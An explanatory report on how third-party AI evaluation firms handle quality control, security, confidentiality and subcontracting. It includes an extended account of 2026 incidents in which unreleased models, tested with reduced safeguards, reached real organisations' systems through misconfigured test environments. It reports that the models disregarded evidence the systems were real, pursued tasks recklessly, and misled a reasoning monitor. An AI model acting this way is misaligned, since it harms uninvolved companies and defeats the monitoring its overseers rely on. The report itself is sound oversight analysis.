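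Two reviewers can agree because they share the same mistake, so calibration compares their judgements with a known answer. METR did this with its estimates of how long tasks take people, which its staff sometimes have to make because nobody has completed the task under timed conditions. For tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, METR calculated that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task that staff put at eight hours could therefore take a person anywhere from two to 32 hours.

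The result reflects poorly on METR, which deserves credit for publishing it. It matters most for the hardest tasks, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) included measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR thinks most of the longest estimates are probably too long, which would make the strongest models look better than they are.

Automated graders need checking too. Many evaluators use one AI model to mark another's answers, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to compare the marks with human judgements on a representative sample. A firm that changes its grading model should repeat the comparison, because the new grader may be stricter.

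METR explains on its results page that several people check each flagged run, but the page does not show how often they disagree. An evaluator could publish that rate each year, along with the number of reports that had a full independent review, the number that reviewers sent back and the number that the firm later corrected. If reviewers sent back none of 60 reports, the firm might have excellent evaluators, but its board should ask whether the reviewers felt free to send one back.

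## Test systems, security and confidential information

METR's time horizon error affected every model's results because the evaluations used the same software. An evaluation firm's engagements usually also share servers, network settings and test scenarios. Sharing saves money and makes results easier to compare, but one wrong setting can affect every client.

Suppose a firm does 60 engagements a year, and any newly built test system has a 5% chance of leaving an internet connection open by mistake. If each team builds its own system, the firm should expect about three faulty engagements a year. If all 60 teams use one system, the average is still three, but the firm has a 95% chance of no faulty engagements and a 5% chance of 60. The shared system is probably still the better choice, because an engineer could spend a month checking it, but would have less than three hours for each of 60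 separate systems in the same time. The firm only gets this benefit if someone does the checking.

### Wrong results, leaks and harm to outsiders

A fault in a test system can damage different people, and the firm needs different controls to protect them.

| Failure | Who suffers | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | Readers who rely on the report | Trial runs with known answers, and rescoring |
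| Leak of confidential information | The developer whose secrets get out | Limits on who can see what, and separate public and internal systems |
| Harm to an outsider | A company or person with no part in the test | Isolation from the internet, live monitoring and authority to stop |

A perfectly isolated test system can still produce a wrong score. A firm that guards its clients' secrets well may be slow to warn one client about a fault it found while working for another. One event can also cause more than one kind of damage. For example, a model that spends hours inside a real company's systems instead of attacking its fictional target harms that company and may get a misleading score.

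### The breaches during Irregular's tests

Irregular, a commercial security tester, runs hacking exercises on unreleased models for several developers. The developers often reduce the models' safeguards for these tests to see what the models can do. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests, because an internet connection was open by mistake.

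Anthropic confirmed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Irregular was the partner in all three incidents it disclosed on 30 July. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and wrote that the same partner had built all four evaluations. The July attack on Hugging Face and an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that month were separate cases.

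| Developer | When the breaches happened | When the developer learned of them | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | 23–24 July, from its own review; the January one in August | 30 July; the January one in September |
| OpenAI | Not stated by OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated by Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August |
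| Google | May | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September |

Anthropic, a client of Irregular, found the problem before Irregular did. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own past tests for similar incidents and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It had found three incidents by 24 July, and notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

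Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026), within two days of receiving the warning, which was reasonably quick. But Anthropic had waited three days to tell Irregular, and other developers' models may have kept running on the faulty system over that weekend.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular described a test about a dishonest employee, for which its engineers had invented a company. Irregular normally checks that such names are not in use, but this time it missed a little-known website with the same name. Most models stayed inside the simulation, but a few went to the real site. The shared name would have done no harm if the internet connection had been closed. Irregular also wrote that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, so its staff had little time to look for mistakes.

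Google waited longest to disclose its breaches publicly. It told the three affected companies but, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, saw no need for a public announcement because the breaches had not harmed them. Google confirmed the breaches only after the Wall Street Journal reported them. The same day, Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

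Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that the events suggest a problem with a supplier rather than with the models, because they stemmed from one badly configured test system and not from four developers losing control of four models.

Irregular had published its own account in August. It wrote that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, but Google had not yet commented, so readers would have concluded that only three developers were involved. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, complained that Irregular still had not given the total number of incidents. An evaluator often cannot name its clients, but it could negotiate the right to publish a notice about its own systems within, say, 14 days. The notice would describe the fault and give the dates and the number of clients and outside organisations affected.

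### Who was responsible

The companies do not agree about whose mistake it was. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to a spokesperson quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI also attributed the breach to a misconfiguration in Irregular's tests, but did not say who had made it. Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and wrote that neither had known the connection was open.

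Irregular acknowledged that its environments had unintentionally provided internet access. It promised to document each test's set-up with its customers to prevent "future misunderstandings", so it seems to share Anthropic's view that communication failed on both sides. None of the companies has published the instructions that Irregular received or Irregular's record of network settings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Irregular overlooked a clear request for isolation or never received one.

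Irregular and Anthropic also differ on how many scenarios were faulty. Irregular traced the fault to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Irregular could fix a single faulty scenario by withdrawing it, but if three were faulty, the cause was probably something they shared, and Irregular would need to check every other test that used it.

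Anthropic conceded that both companies could have checked the connection beforehand, watched the logs during the tests and read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its own security but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

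Meta has faced similar questions. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model had changed the other company's internal systems. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised doubts about Meta's containment, its live detection of unusual activity, and its rules for approving tests with reduced safeguards. Meta had chosen to rely on Irregular's settings, though it may be right that Irregular left the connection open.

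The models' behaviour also contributed. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, because it had told its models that they had no internet access. By September it had concluded that the models had also disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

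### METR's six confidentiality levels

Evaluators that test unreleased models also hold secrets that competitors and criminals would want. Even knowing that a particular developer has a new model ready for testing can be valuable.

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", and has publicly described only the highest and lowest. The most restricted level covers a private model's abilities, the timetable for testing it and the name of its developer. Only the researchers directly involved may know this information, and only they can use the model or see its answers. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

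METR builds the levels into its software so that staff don't have to remember them. Each document and chat channel has its level at the start of its name, and staff cannot share a document outside METR unless someone has marked it for sharing. New employees practise answering awkward questions in a one-to-one training session. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on the screen outside a room or a bet on a public forecasting site. Even denying that METR has access to a model can reveal information, because people can then infer that it does have access when it declines to answer.

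METR logs mistakes and near-misses, discusses what went wrong and praises staff who handle secrets carefully. In a larger organisation, the founder will not hear about most mistakes, so the log becomes the main way to find out whether people follow the rules.

Apollo Research follows the principle of least privilege, sharing sensitive information with as few people as practical. Every new project starts at the highest privacy level, and anyone who wants to lower it has to justify the change. This is safer than sorting projects by sensitivity when staff are busy or forgetful, because a project that nobody has classified stays private. But colleagues can't see even a harmless project until someone justifies opening it.

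Outside certification gives clients some evidence that these controls exist. By February 2026 METR had a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor checks whether a firm's security controls are suitably designed as of a particular date. In November 2025 Apollo was working towards the more demanding Type II, for which the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. It was also working towards two international standards, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI.

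### METR's security incidents in March and May

METR had two security incidents within months of describing these measures. According to METR (2026), both involved outsiders trying to get into its systems, not a model escaping from a test. METR believes the outsiders reached no sensitive information, and it treated both incidents as near-misses.

In March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a METR access key for publicly available models. The researcher intended the server to require a login, but a software fault turned off the login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker stole the key and used about $600,000 worth of model time over three weeks.

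METR gave three reasons for not noticing the extra use sooner. Its evaluations normally use large amounts of model time and produce many odd error messages, so the extra use didn't stand out. Not all staff could see blocked requests on its usage dashboard. The developer had given METR the model time for free, so there was no bill and no spending limit. A firm that pays for its model time would probably have received an unusually large bill within a month. An evaluator with free access has to set up its own warning, and METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

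METR's separation of information limited the damage, because the researcher had no access to sensitive material. However, its rules for personal servers had not been clear enough, and its certification did not prevent the theft. METR has since tightened the rules on putting its data or keys on equipment it does not own, and researchers now need a security review before they make an application public.

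In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. While the hackers were probing its public systems, METR accidentally exposed a way to search an internal database through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to cover only publicly available models, but it also held some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it, and METR paid a reward. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the flaw or read private data.

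METR had taken the faulty search tool offline in its first response to the hackers, but staff put it back a few days later without noticing the flaw. A second person checking the tool before it went back online might have found the flaw.

METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public applications to a separate environment and increased its monitoring. Several of the AI companies it works with read a draft of its account before publication, and METR made some minor wording changes at their suggestion. METR rightly disclosed this, but readers cannot judge how minor the changes were.

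### Controls that do not need the founder

In a firm of six, the founder might remember to ask whether the test network is closed, but a larger firm has to make the question part of its procedure, so that no test can start until someone has answered it.

Checking isolation before a run is much more effective than reading transcripts afterwards. Irregular estimated that the breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of one in 10,000, a reviewer who read 500 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 5% chance of finding a breach, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. But an engineer who tried to reach the internet from the test machines would have found the open connection before the first run, because it was there whether or not a model used it.

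Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who test its models with reduced safeguards to confirm that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. They should also check that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its intended target will often look for another. Evaluators should instruct the model, for example, not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no connection, because the instruction still applies if a connection is open by mistake. Irregular plans to recheck the fictional names in its scenarios before each run, since somebody may register a matching website after the engineers write the scenario.

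An evaluator with several clients may receive several versions of these rules. If the clients' tests share a system, the evaluator should apply the strictest version to all of them.

Some tests need internet access because real attackers have it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tests and would not restore it until it had a new way to contain them. Two people should approve any exception a firm makes, including one from outside the engagement team. The same rule should cover making an internal service public and turning a system back on after an incident. Approval takes perhaps half an hour each time, and the second person has to check the setting itself, because the firm gains nothing if she only signs the form.

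Somebody also has to watch the tests as they run. Irregular pointed out that this is hard in cybersecurity work, because a model doing what the test requires looks like an attacker. The monitor therefore needs to know which systems are in scope, and it should check network traffic as well as the model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads that reasoning, would have missed its most worrying incident, because the model's claims to be in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the same behaviour reliably.

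AISI's July incident was detected much sooner than Anthropic's January breach, which went unnoticed until August. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and some of them took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The test began on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days later, which is still a long time. Its staff then stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour.

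To respond that quickly after an alert, a firm should let whoever is on duty stop a test without asking permission, including at night, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Stopping will often be unpopular, because if a client expects results within 48 to 72 hours, a one-day pause uses up a third to a half of that time. The firm should therefore promise in writing that nobody will be penalised for a false alarm, and the person on duty should not report to the manager of that client's account.

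The firm then has to notify clients. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after it detected the activity. A contract could require a first notice within 24 hours, even if the firm knows little by then. The notice should go to every client whose tests used the faulty system, because clients that aren't told won't know to search their own records.

That search can also miss incidents. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. It had used an AI agent to decide which runs to examine, and the agent missed a batch that also had internet access and included the January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet use, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

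An evaluator should be able to look up the network settings and software version of every run. If it then finds an open network connection, it can list all the runs that had one instead of searching millions of transcripts for the consequences. It should rescore those runs and correct any report that relied on them.

### Secrecy and independent review

Limiting who may know about an engagement also reduces the number of people who can check it. If only the evaluation team can see a model's output, as at METR, nobody else can notice if the team marks a cheating run as a success.

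A small firm may have few people eligible to review a given test. Of 40 employees, perhaps ten know enough about cybersecurity to review a hacking test. Suppose four of them are running the test, two are working on a competing developer's private model, and one owns shares in the developer being tested. That leaves three possible reviewers, and each needs the firm's permission to see the material before starting.

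Firms usually have cleared reviewers, people outside the engagement team whom the firm authorises in advance to see a particular client's confidential material. The contract should name them, or at least state their number. Otherwise the firm may have to ask for permission during the last week of testing, when a developer that dislikes the early results could be slow to reply.

Clearing two reviewers for a team of four raises the number of people who know the secret from four to six. Most developers should accept that increase in return for a checked result. But a reviewer who works on many engagements will learn the secrets of several competing developers, making her account the most attractive one for a thief to steal. The firm can limit this risk by clearing different reviewers for different developers, giving them access only through the firm's own computers, and ending that access when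 the review is finished. In a field this small, however, a firm may not have enough qualified people to use different reviewers for different developers.

If the same two cleared reviewers check every secret engagement, they may also both miss errors that a newcomer would notice. Colleagues without clearance can still help by reviewing the parts that aren't secret. More of METR's staff can see its methods, tasks and infrastructure than can see its clients' information, so many people can look for errors in them. But for each evaluation of a private model, METR makes a secret copy of its code that only the evaluation team can see. The cleared reviewer should compare that copy with the common version and check every difference, because nobody else outside the team can.

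An organisation can also give outside reviewers access to confidential information. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators. The arrangement was useful even before the investigation began, because while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found the batch of transcripts it had missed.

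## Subcontractors, affiliates and other intermediaries

An evaluation firm that has too few qualified reviewers, or no biologists, can bring in another organisation. This lets it accept work its own staff could not do, but whoever signs the report will have seen less of the evidence.

### Who instructs, who pays and who answers for mistakes

A lead auditor contracts with the developer and hires specialists for the parts of the audit it cannot do itself. A licensor lets other evaluators run its test protocol. In a network, separate firms share a name and methods. A fund or public body can also commission an evaluation, choosing the question and the evaluator.

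| Arrangement | Who instructs the testers | Who holds the raw evidence | Who pays the testers | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor with specialists | The lead | Each specialist, unless the contract gives the lead a copy | The lead, from the developer's fee | The lead to the developer and readers; the specialist to the lead |
| Licensed protocol | The licensee, within the protocol | The licensee | The licensee's clients or donors | The licensee for the test; the licensor for flaws in the protocol, if the licence provides for it |
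| Network with a shared name | The local firm, using the network's methods | The local firm | The local firm's clients | The local firm, and only sometimes the central body |
| Commissioned work | The evaluator, within the terms of the commission | The evaluator | The fund or public body | The evaluator for the findings; the commissioner for the question it chose |

In all four cases, readers may trust an organisation that has never seen the raw runs. A lead auditor that receives only a finished report cannot tell whether the specialist counted a cheating run as a success, so its contract should give it the run logs from the start.

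*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes government contractors from outside groups that develop tests with grants, and notes that the line between developing a test and conducting it can blur. If the US AI Safety Institute and Scale AI had jointly written a faulty task under their agreement, Scale would have run it, and a developer who received a wrong score would have wanted to know which of the two had to fix the error.

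Commissioned work can also involve somebody who controls publication. *Latest from the FMF* describes a laboratory study that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, funded to test whether AI helps beginners with advanced biology. One group had an AI assistant and the other had only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results first and decide whether and when to release them. The review is reasonable because some results in this field could help criminals. But if the board holds back a result, outsiders can't tell whether it was dangerous to publish or merely embarrassing to the companies that paid for the study. The board could at least announce the dates on which it received the results and made its decision.

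### An audit with three specialists

In this invented example, a developer claims that its new AI agent poses no serious biological, cyber or loss-of-control risk. (Loss of control means the agent acts against its supervisors' wishes.) A large professional-services firm agrees to lead an audit of the claim for $2 million. It pays three specialist evaluators $300,000 each for three weeks' work and keeps $1.1 million for managing, checking and writing up the audit.

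The biology team asks the public chat version for help with dangerous laboratory procedures. The cyber team gives the agent a web browser and coding tools and has it attack a practice network. The third team studies the version that the developer's own engineers use and checks whether it evades monitoring.

The developer also sells drug companies a version that can operate biological design software. The biology team's contract covers "the model's answers" and the cyber team's covers "tool use". The biology team assumes that any version with tools is the cyber team's responsibility, and the cyber team has no reason to use biology software.

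| Version of the agent | Biology team | Cyber team | Loss-of-control team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat, no tools | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Customer version with browser and coding tools | Not tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Drug-company version with biology software | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Internal version for the developer's engineers | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |

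All three teams could write careful, honest reports, and the lead could truthfully write that its specialists had found no serious weakness. Readers would still wrongly assume that this covered the version sold to drug companies. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", in which the auditor examines part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. They still support subcontracting and consortia when one auditor lacks the necessary expertise.

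The lead could have found the gap by filling in this table before the work began. The lead has to take the list of versions from the developer's own records, because the specialists' contracts omit the version everyone forgot. Some blanks are harmless, since a chat version without tools has little chance of escaping control. The lead should write a reason beside each blank it leaves.

The gap may remain for lack of money even after somebody notices it. Suppose the biology team learns about the drug-company version in its second week and asks for one more week, at $100,000. The lead must either pay from its own $1.1 million or ask the developer for the money, and the developer may prefer not to know what the extra tests would find. The original contract could set aside $200,000 for extra tests that the lead can order without the developer's approval. The lead should have to return any unspent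 money so that it doesn't profit from ordering no tests.

### What the lead should re-check before signing

The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways for an outsider to check a developer's tests, and a lead auditor could use them to check its specialists' work. Replication means running a test again, usually where the result is surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. In a methodology review, the reviewer checks whether the test measures the right thing, such as the ability to make a weapon rather than general knowledge of microbiology. In a holistic review, the reviewer checks the whole argument from the evidence to the safety conclusion.

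The lead needs all three checks because each one misses something. A methodology review won't reveal that a test crashed halfway through, and replication can repeat a test that measures the wrong thing. A holistic review is the most likely to find the missing drug-company version, but it relies on documents, which may describe a safeguard that doesn't work in practice.

Before signing, the lead in the example should do at least the following:

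- Compare the model version and safeguard settings in each team's logs with those the developer plans to release.
- Choose a sample of raw runs from each team and have a qualified person outside that team read them.
- Repeat any test whose result falls close to the pass mark.
- Ask each team to approve the lead's summary of its findings in writing.
- Check each team's conflicts of interest, including other work for the developer.

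The lead auditor should also test the isolation of any network that a specialist uses. Several developers relied on Irregular's settings before their models reached real companies, and a lead could easily make the same mistake.

If a professional-services firm employs no one who can judge the biology, it should pay a second biologist to review the work, and the biology team should not choose the reviewer.

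Financial auditors have detailed rules for work done by other audit firms, because large companies have subsidiaries in many countries. Under international standards, the lead auditor must direct and review the other auditors' work and takes sole responsibility for the opinion. Its report normally may not mention the other auditors. American rules also allow the lead auditor to divide responsibility with another firm if the report discloses the division and how much of the company the other firm audited.

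For AI, the best arrangement would combine the two. The report should name each specialist and what it tested, because readers may know that a firm is excellent at cybersecurity but new to biology. The lead should still be responsible for the whole conclusion. If it could pass responsibility for each part to a specialist, nobody would be responsible for the drug-company version.

### How METR and RAND divided Canary

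Canary is a collaboration between two specialists, METR and the research institute RAND. METR concentrates on what AI systems can do on their own, and RAND mainly on how people could misuse them. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at TED, helped raise about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR's work. RAND also uses some of its own discretionary funds for related research, according to its *Canary*.

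METR and RAND are partners, and neither is a subcontractor of the other. Each can work on what it does best. METR did not have to build a biosecurity department, and RAND did not have to learn how to test autonomous agents from scratch.

Some risks involve both misuse and autonomy. If a criminal tells an AI agent to attack a hospital and the agent plans and carries out the attack over several days, the criminal is misusing the model, but the danger depends on how well the agent works alone. METR and RAND could each reasonably expect the other to test this. The public descriptions of Canary do not name anyone who would sign a joint conclusion about a model. The partners would need such a person if they issued a joint safety finding, though a research project can do without one.

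The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) states the goal that by 2027 any new AI system can undergo rigorous safety evaluations before release. METR and RAND can supply the methods, but they can't make developers allow enough time to use them. SecureBio had four days with Astra, which suggests that time may be the harder problem.

### Outside use of METR's protocols

METR originally hoped others would run many of its tests. In its early post about auditing, it wrote that its top priority was the science of evaluation and that it could succeed without being an auditor. It wanted to build protocols for governments, developers' internal teams and other third parties as well as its own staff. Whether it expanded its own testing would depend partly on how well the others performed.

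METR's software has seen the clearest outside use so far. The Audacious Project reported in 2024 that Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, was already using METR's open-source tools. That shows the tools were useful, but not that the institute followed a complete METR protocol, with METR's tasks, scoring rules and checks for cheating. METR has since moved its own time horizon work to Inspect, a testing framework that the institute built. METR now does far more evaluation itself than the early post suggested.

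A complete protocol is harder to hand over than software, because the people running it still have to use judgement. Suppose two licensees each run the same 100 tests on the same model, and it appears to succeed in 50. One licensee accepts all 50. The other reads the runs, finds eight cases of cheating and reports 42. If the developer's policy requires extra safeguards at 45 successes, the developer has to add them only if the first licensee does the evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum makes the related point that without common technical standards, assessors design their tests differently and their results are hard to compare.

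A licensor could require new licensees to rescore old runs with known answers, as a firm would with new employees. The licensor should also have the right to inspect raw runs, repeat tests and withdraw its name. METR gives up most of this control when it releases software openly, since anybody can download and change it. Open release spreads a method faster and lets more people find its flaws, so it suits tools and analysis code. A licence makes more sense when an evaluator wants to advertise that it used METR's method.

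Licensing can also spread mistakes. If ten licensees had used the software behind METR's time horizon error, all ten might have had to correct their reports. The licensor therefore needs a current list of licensees and the software version each one uses. Each licence should also set a deadline for publishing corrections.

### The accounting networks and Parmalat

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, are each a network of legally separate national firms rather than a single global company. Local partners generally own these firms. One reason for this structure is that many countries require locally qualified accountants to control an audit firm.

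Each of the four networks has a central company, registered in England, that coordinates the national firms but does not audit clients. The firms pay towards its costs and agree to use common methods, software and training. The networks also inspect their members' finished audits, often with reviewers from other countries, and can require improvements or, as a last resort, expel a firm. Under ISQM 1, each national firm must still make sure the network's methods work for its own audits.

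The networks state in their legal documents that each firm is responsible for its own work and that the central company is not liable for it, even though the shared name suggests that a client will get similar work in Milan and New York. An investor who relied on a bad Italian audit may therefore have to claim against an Italian partnership or company with far less money than the global brand suggests.

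The collapse of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, in December 2003 tested this separation. Deloitte's Italian firm was the lead auditor, and the Italian firm of a smaller network, Grant Thornton, audited some subsidiaries, including Bonlat in the Cayman Islands. Bonlat claimed to have almost €4 billion in a Bank of America account that did not exist. Grant Thornton had accepted a forged letter confirming the balance, and Deloitte relied on Grant Thornton's work in its opinion on the whole group. Deloitte would probably have discovered the fraud if it had contacted the bank itself.

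Grant Thornton's central body expelled its Italian firm within weeks, which protected the name but did not help investors who had already lost money. Investors also sued Deloitte's central body in New York, and in January 2009 Judge Lewis Kaplan refused to dismiss the central body from the case before trial. He held that a jury could find that Deloitte's Italian firm had acted as its agent. The parties settled later that year, so no jury decided the question.

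Closer control of member firms makes it easier for a court to hold the central body responsible for them, so a network that wants to limit its liability may supervise its members less than it should. Evaluators that set up a network could avoid this problem by accepting some liability from the start. For example, the central body could promise to repeat, at its own expense, any evaluation under its name that turns out to be seriously flawed, and buy insurance for larger claims.

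Legal separation doesn't protect a firm's reputation from an affiliate's failure. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in the United States after the Enron scandal, its affiliates in other countries soon lost clients and mostly joined competitors, though many of them had never worked on Enron.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

Two companies in the TÜV Rheinland group divided the work in the Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) case. The German company TÜV Rheinland LGA Products was the notified body, which means it had official authority to approve medical devices for sale in Europe. TÜV Rheinland France carried out checks at PIP's factory.

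French courts have disagreed for years about whether the TÜV companies were at fault.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Both TÜV companies liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | No fault by TÜV |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases | Cancelled the 2015 judgment and sent the case to Paris |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | In TÜV's favour, according to its lawyer |
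| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV liable, in another case |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Notified body partly liable; many claims rejected |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirmed TÜV's liability but cancelled parts of the appeal judgments |

The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) described the 2013 judgment against both companies. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) called its February judgment the first by an appeal court to recognise TÜV's liability. In Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV's lawyer objected that the Paris judgment contradicted both a Versailles judgment and a 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice.

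The EU court had ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, but must act if it has evidence that a device may break the rules. The French cases therefore depended heavily on what the auditors could have noticed. Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* reported in 2018 that TÜV maintained the notified body could not have detected PIP's fraud.

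According to the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023), the auditors had access to figures for PIP's purchases of the approved gel. PIP bought too little gel for the number of implants it was making, and in 2004 it bought none. Anyone who compared gel purchases with implant production could have seen the discrepancy without chemical testing. The court regarded the discrepancy as a warning sign that could justify a surprise visit.

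Dividing the work between companies becomes dangerous when the auditor at the factory sees the purchase records but can't suspend a certificate, and the official who can suspend it never sees the records. Each company can then argue that the other was responsible. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) distinguishes the notified body from TÜV's French company. But Le Quotidien du Médecin quoted the judges as finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, and that the French company's professional liability was established.

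The litigation continued in 2023, when the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* cancelled part of the February 2021 judgment from Aix-en-Provence. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, describe two more rulings from 2024 on a certifier's liability for failing to make surprise inspections or inspections prompted by the facts.

More than ten years after the first judgment, women with faulty implants were still waiting to learn which company owed them what. AI evaluators that divide an engagement could prevent much of this delay by agreeing in their contract to be jointly liable to anyone they harm, and settling each firm's share of the compensation afterwards. Whoever visits the developer should also have to tell the person who will sign the report about any warning signs within a day.

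### Sampling 25 sites

A network or lead auditor with many affiliates can't repeat all their work, so it has to check a sample. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of the bodies that approve certifiers, has a simple rule for sampling when a certifier's client has many similar sites, such as bank branches or franchise shops.

IAF's mandatory document MD 1 (2023) requires a certifier's first audit to cover at least the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. For 25 similar sites, that means visiting at least five. Each yearly check must cover at least 0.6 times the square root. The renewal audit must cover at least the full square root again, or 0.8 times that if the client's system has worked well.

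| Similar sites | First audit | Yearly check | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 3 | 5, or 4 after a good record |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 10, or 8 after a good record |
| 1,700 | 42 | 25 | 42, or 33 after a good record |

The certifier must choose at least a quarter of the sample at random, or two of the five sites in the first audit. It chooses the rest to differ as much as possible, considering complaints, size and earlier problems. These numbers are minimums, and riskier or more complicated work requires a larger sample. The certifier also audits the central office that runs the common system.

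This rule still applies. The last IAF edition, available in Japanese as ISMS-AC's *ＩＭＳ認証機関認定の実施に係る指針ＭＤ1* (2023), has the same formula. Global ACI took over the IAF's work on 1 January 2026, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions* (2025) had kept the old documents in force until the new body adopted its own. UKAS (2026), Britain's national accreditation body, reported in its August list of publications that TECH-3-001 had replaced MD 1 with no substantive change to the text.

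If three of the 25 sites have serious problems and the certifier picks all five at random, it has only about a 50% chance of visiting any of the three. The rule still makes sense because the sites follow one system under one central office, so a visit to one provides evidence about the others. If a single site has a major failure, the certifier refuses the whole organisation a certificate until the problem is fixed, and the organisation can't drop that site from its application to avoid this.

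AI evaluation engagements vary widely. One team may spend three weeks testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, while another spends four days attacking a different developer's monitoring system. The teams have different experts, tools and access, so good work on the first engagement is weak evidence of good work on the second. Even the same test may need new methods a few months later, when a stronger model can recognise it.

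The IAF lets certifiers audit a sample of an organisation's sites only if those sites do "very similar" work. Otherwise the certifier has to visit every site at the first audit and at renewal, and 30% of them in each yearly check. The sampling rule also does not cover independent organisations that another organisation has gathered under a single management system, which would exclude many loose networks of evaluators.

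An evaluation network could still use square-root sampling for its routine work. Suppose its members complete 25 engagements in a year, of which ten are runs of the same standard cybersecurity test and 15 are custom investigations. The network could re-perform parts of four of the test runs (the square root of ten, rounded up) and review all 15 custom investigations. That makes 19 checks, compared with five if it took the square root of all 25 engagements.

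### When the extra capacity is worth it

The main advantage of intermediaries is speed. A firm might need a year to recruit five good biologists, but could hire an existing team within a month. The team also keeps its own laboratory, colleagues and reputation, which a small department inside a general evaluation firm may struggle to match. When a firm needs a rare skill only twice a year, subcontracting is clearly better than keeping specialists on the payroll.

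Subcontracting gives the lead firm more work to check. A firm with 60 engagements a year already needs 2,400 hours for its quality reviews. If three specialists contribute to each engagement, the firm receives 180 specialist reports. Spending only 15 hours on each would add 2,700 hours, more than doubling the total to 5,100. A firm that subcontracts because its reviewers are too busy may therefore increase their workload. If it skips the extra checks, it avoids that work but knows less about what it signs.

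Several lead auditors may also hire the same specialist. If four firms sign reports on four developers and all use the same biology team, readers may think they have four independent opinions on biological risk when they have one. Naming the specialist in every report would at least let readers see the overlap.

A firm can reasonably use licensees and affiliates for tests it has run many times, because it knows what a normal result looks like and can recognise a strange one. The firm's own staff should run a new kind of test at least a few times before outsourcing it, even if this means turning away work, because a firm that has never run a test will have trouble writing good instructions for it or noticing when somebody has done it badly.

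## Associations governed by evaluators

An evaluation firm's contracts let it inspect its subcontractors' work, but it has no right to inspect its competitors' work, even though a careless report from one of them can damage trust in the whole field. If the firm insists on 20 days with a model, the developer can also hire a competitor that will accept four.

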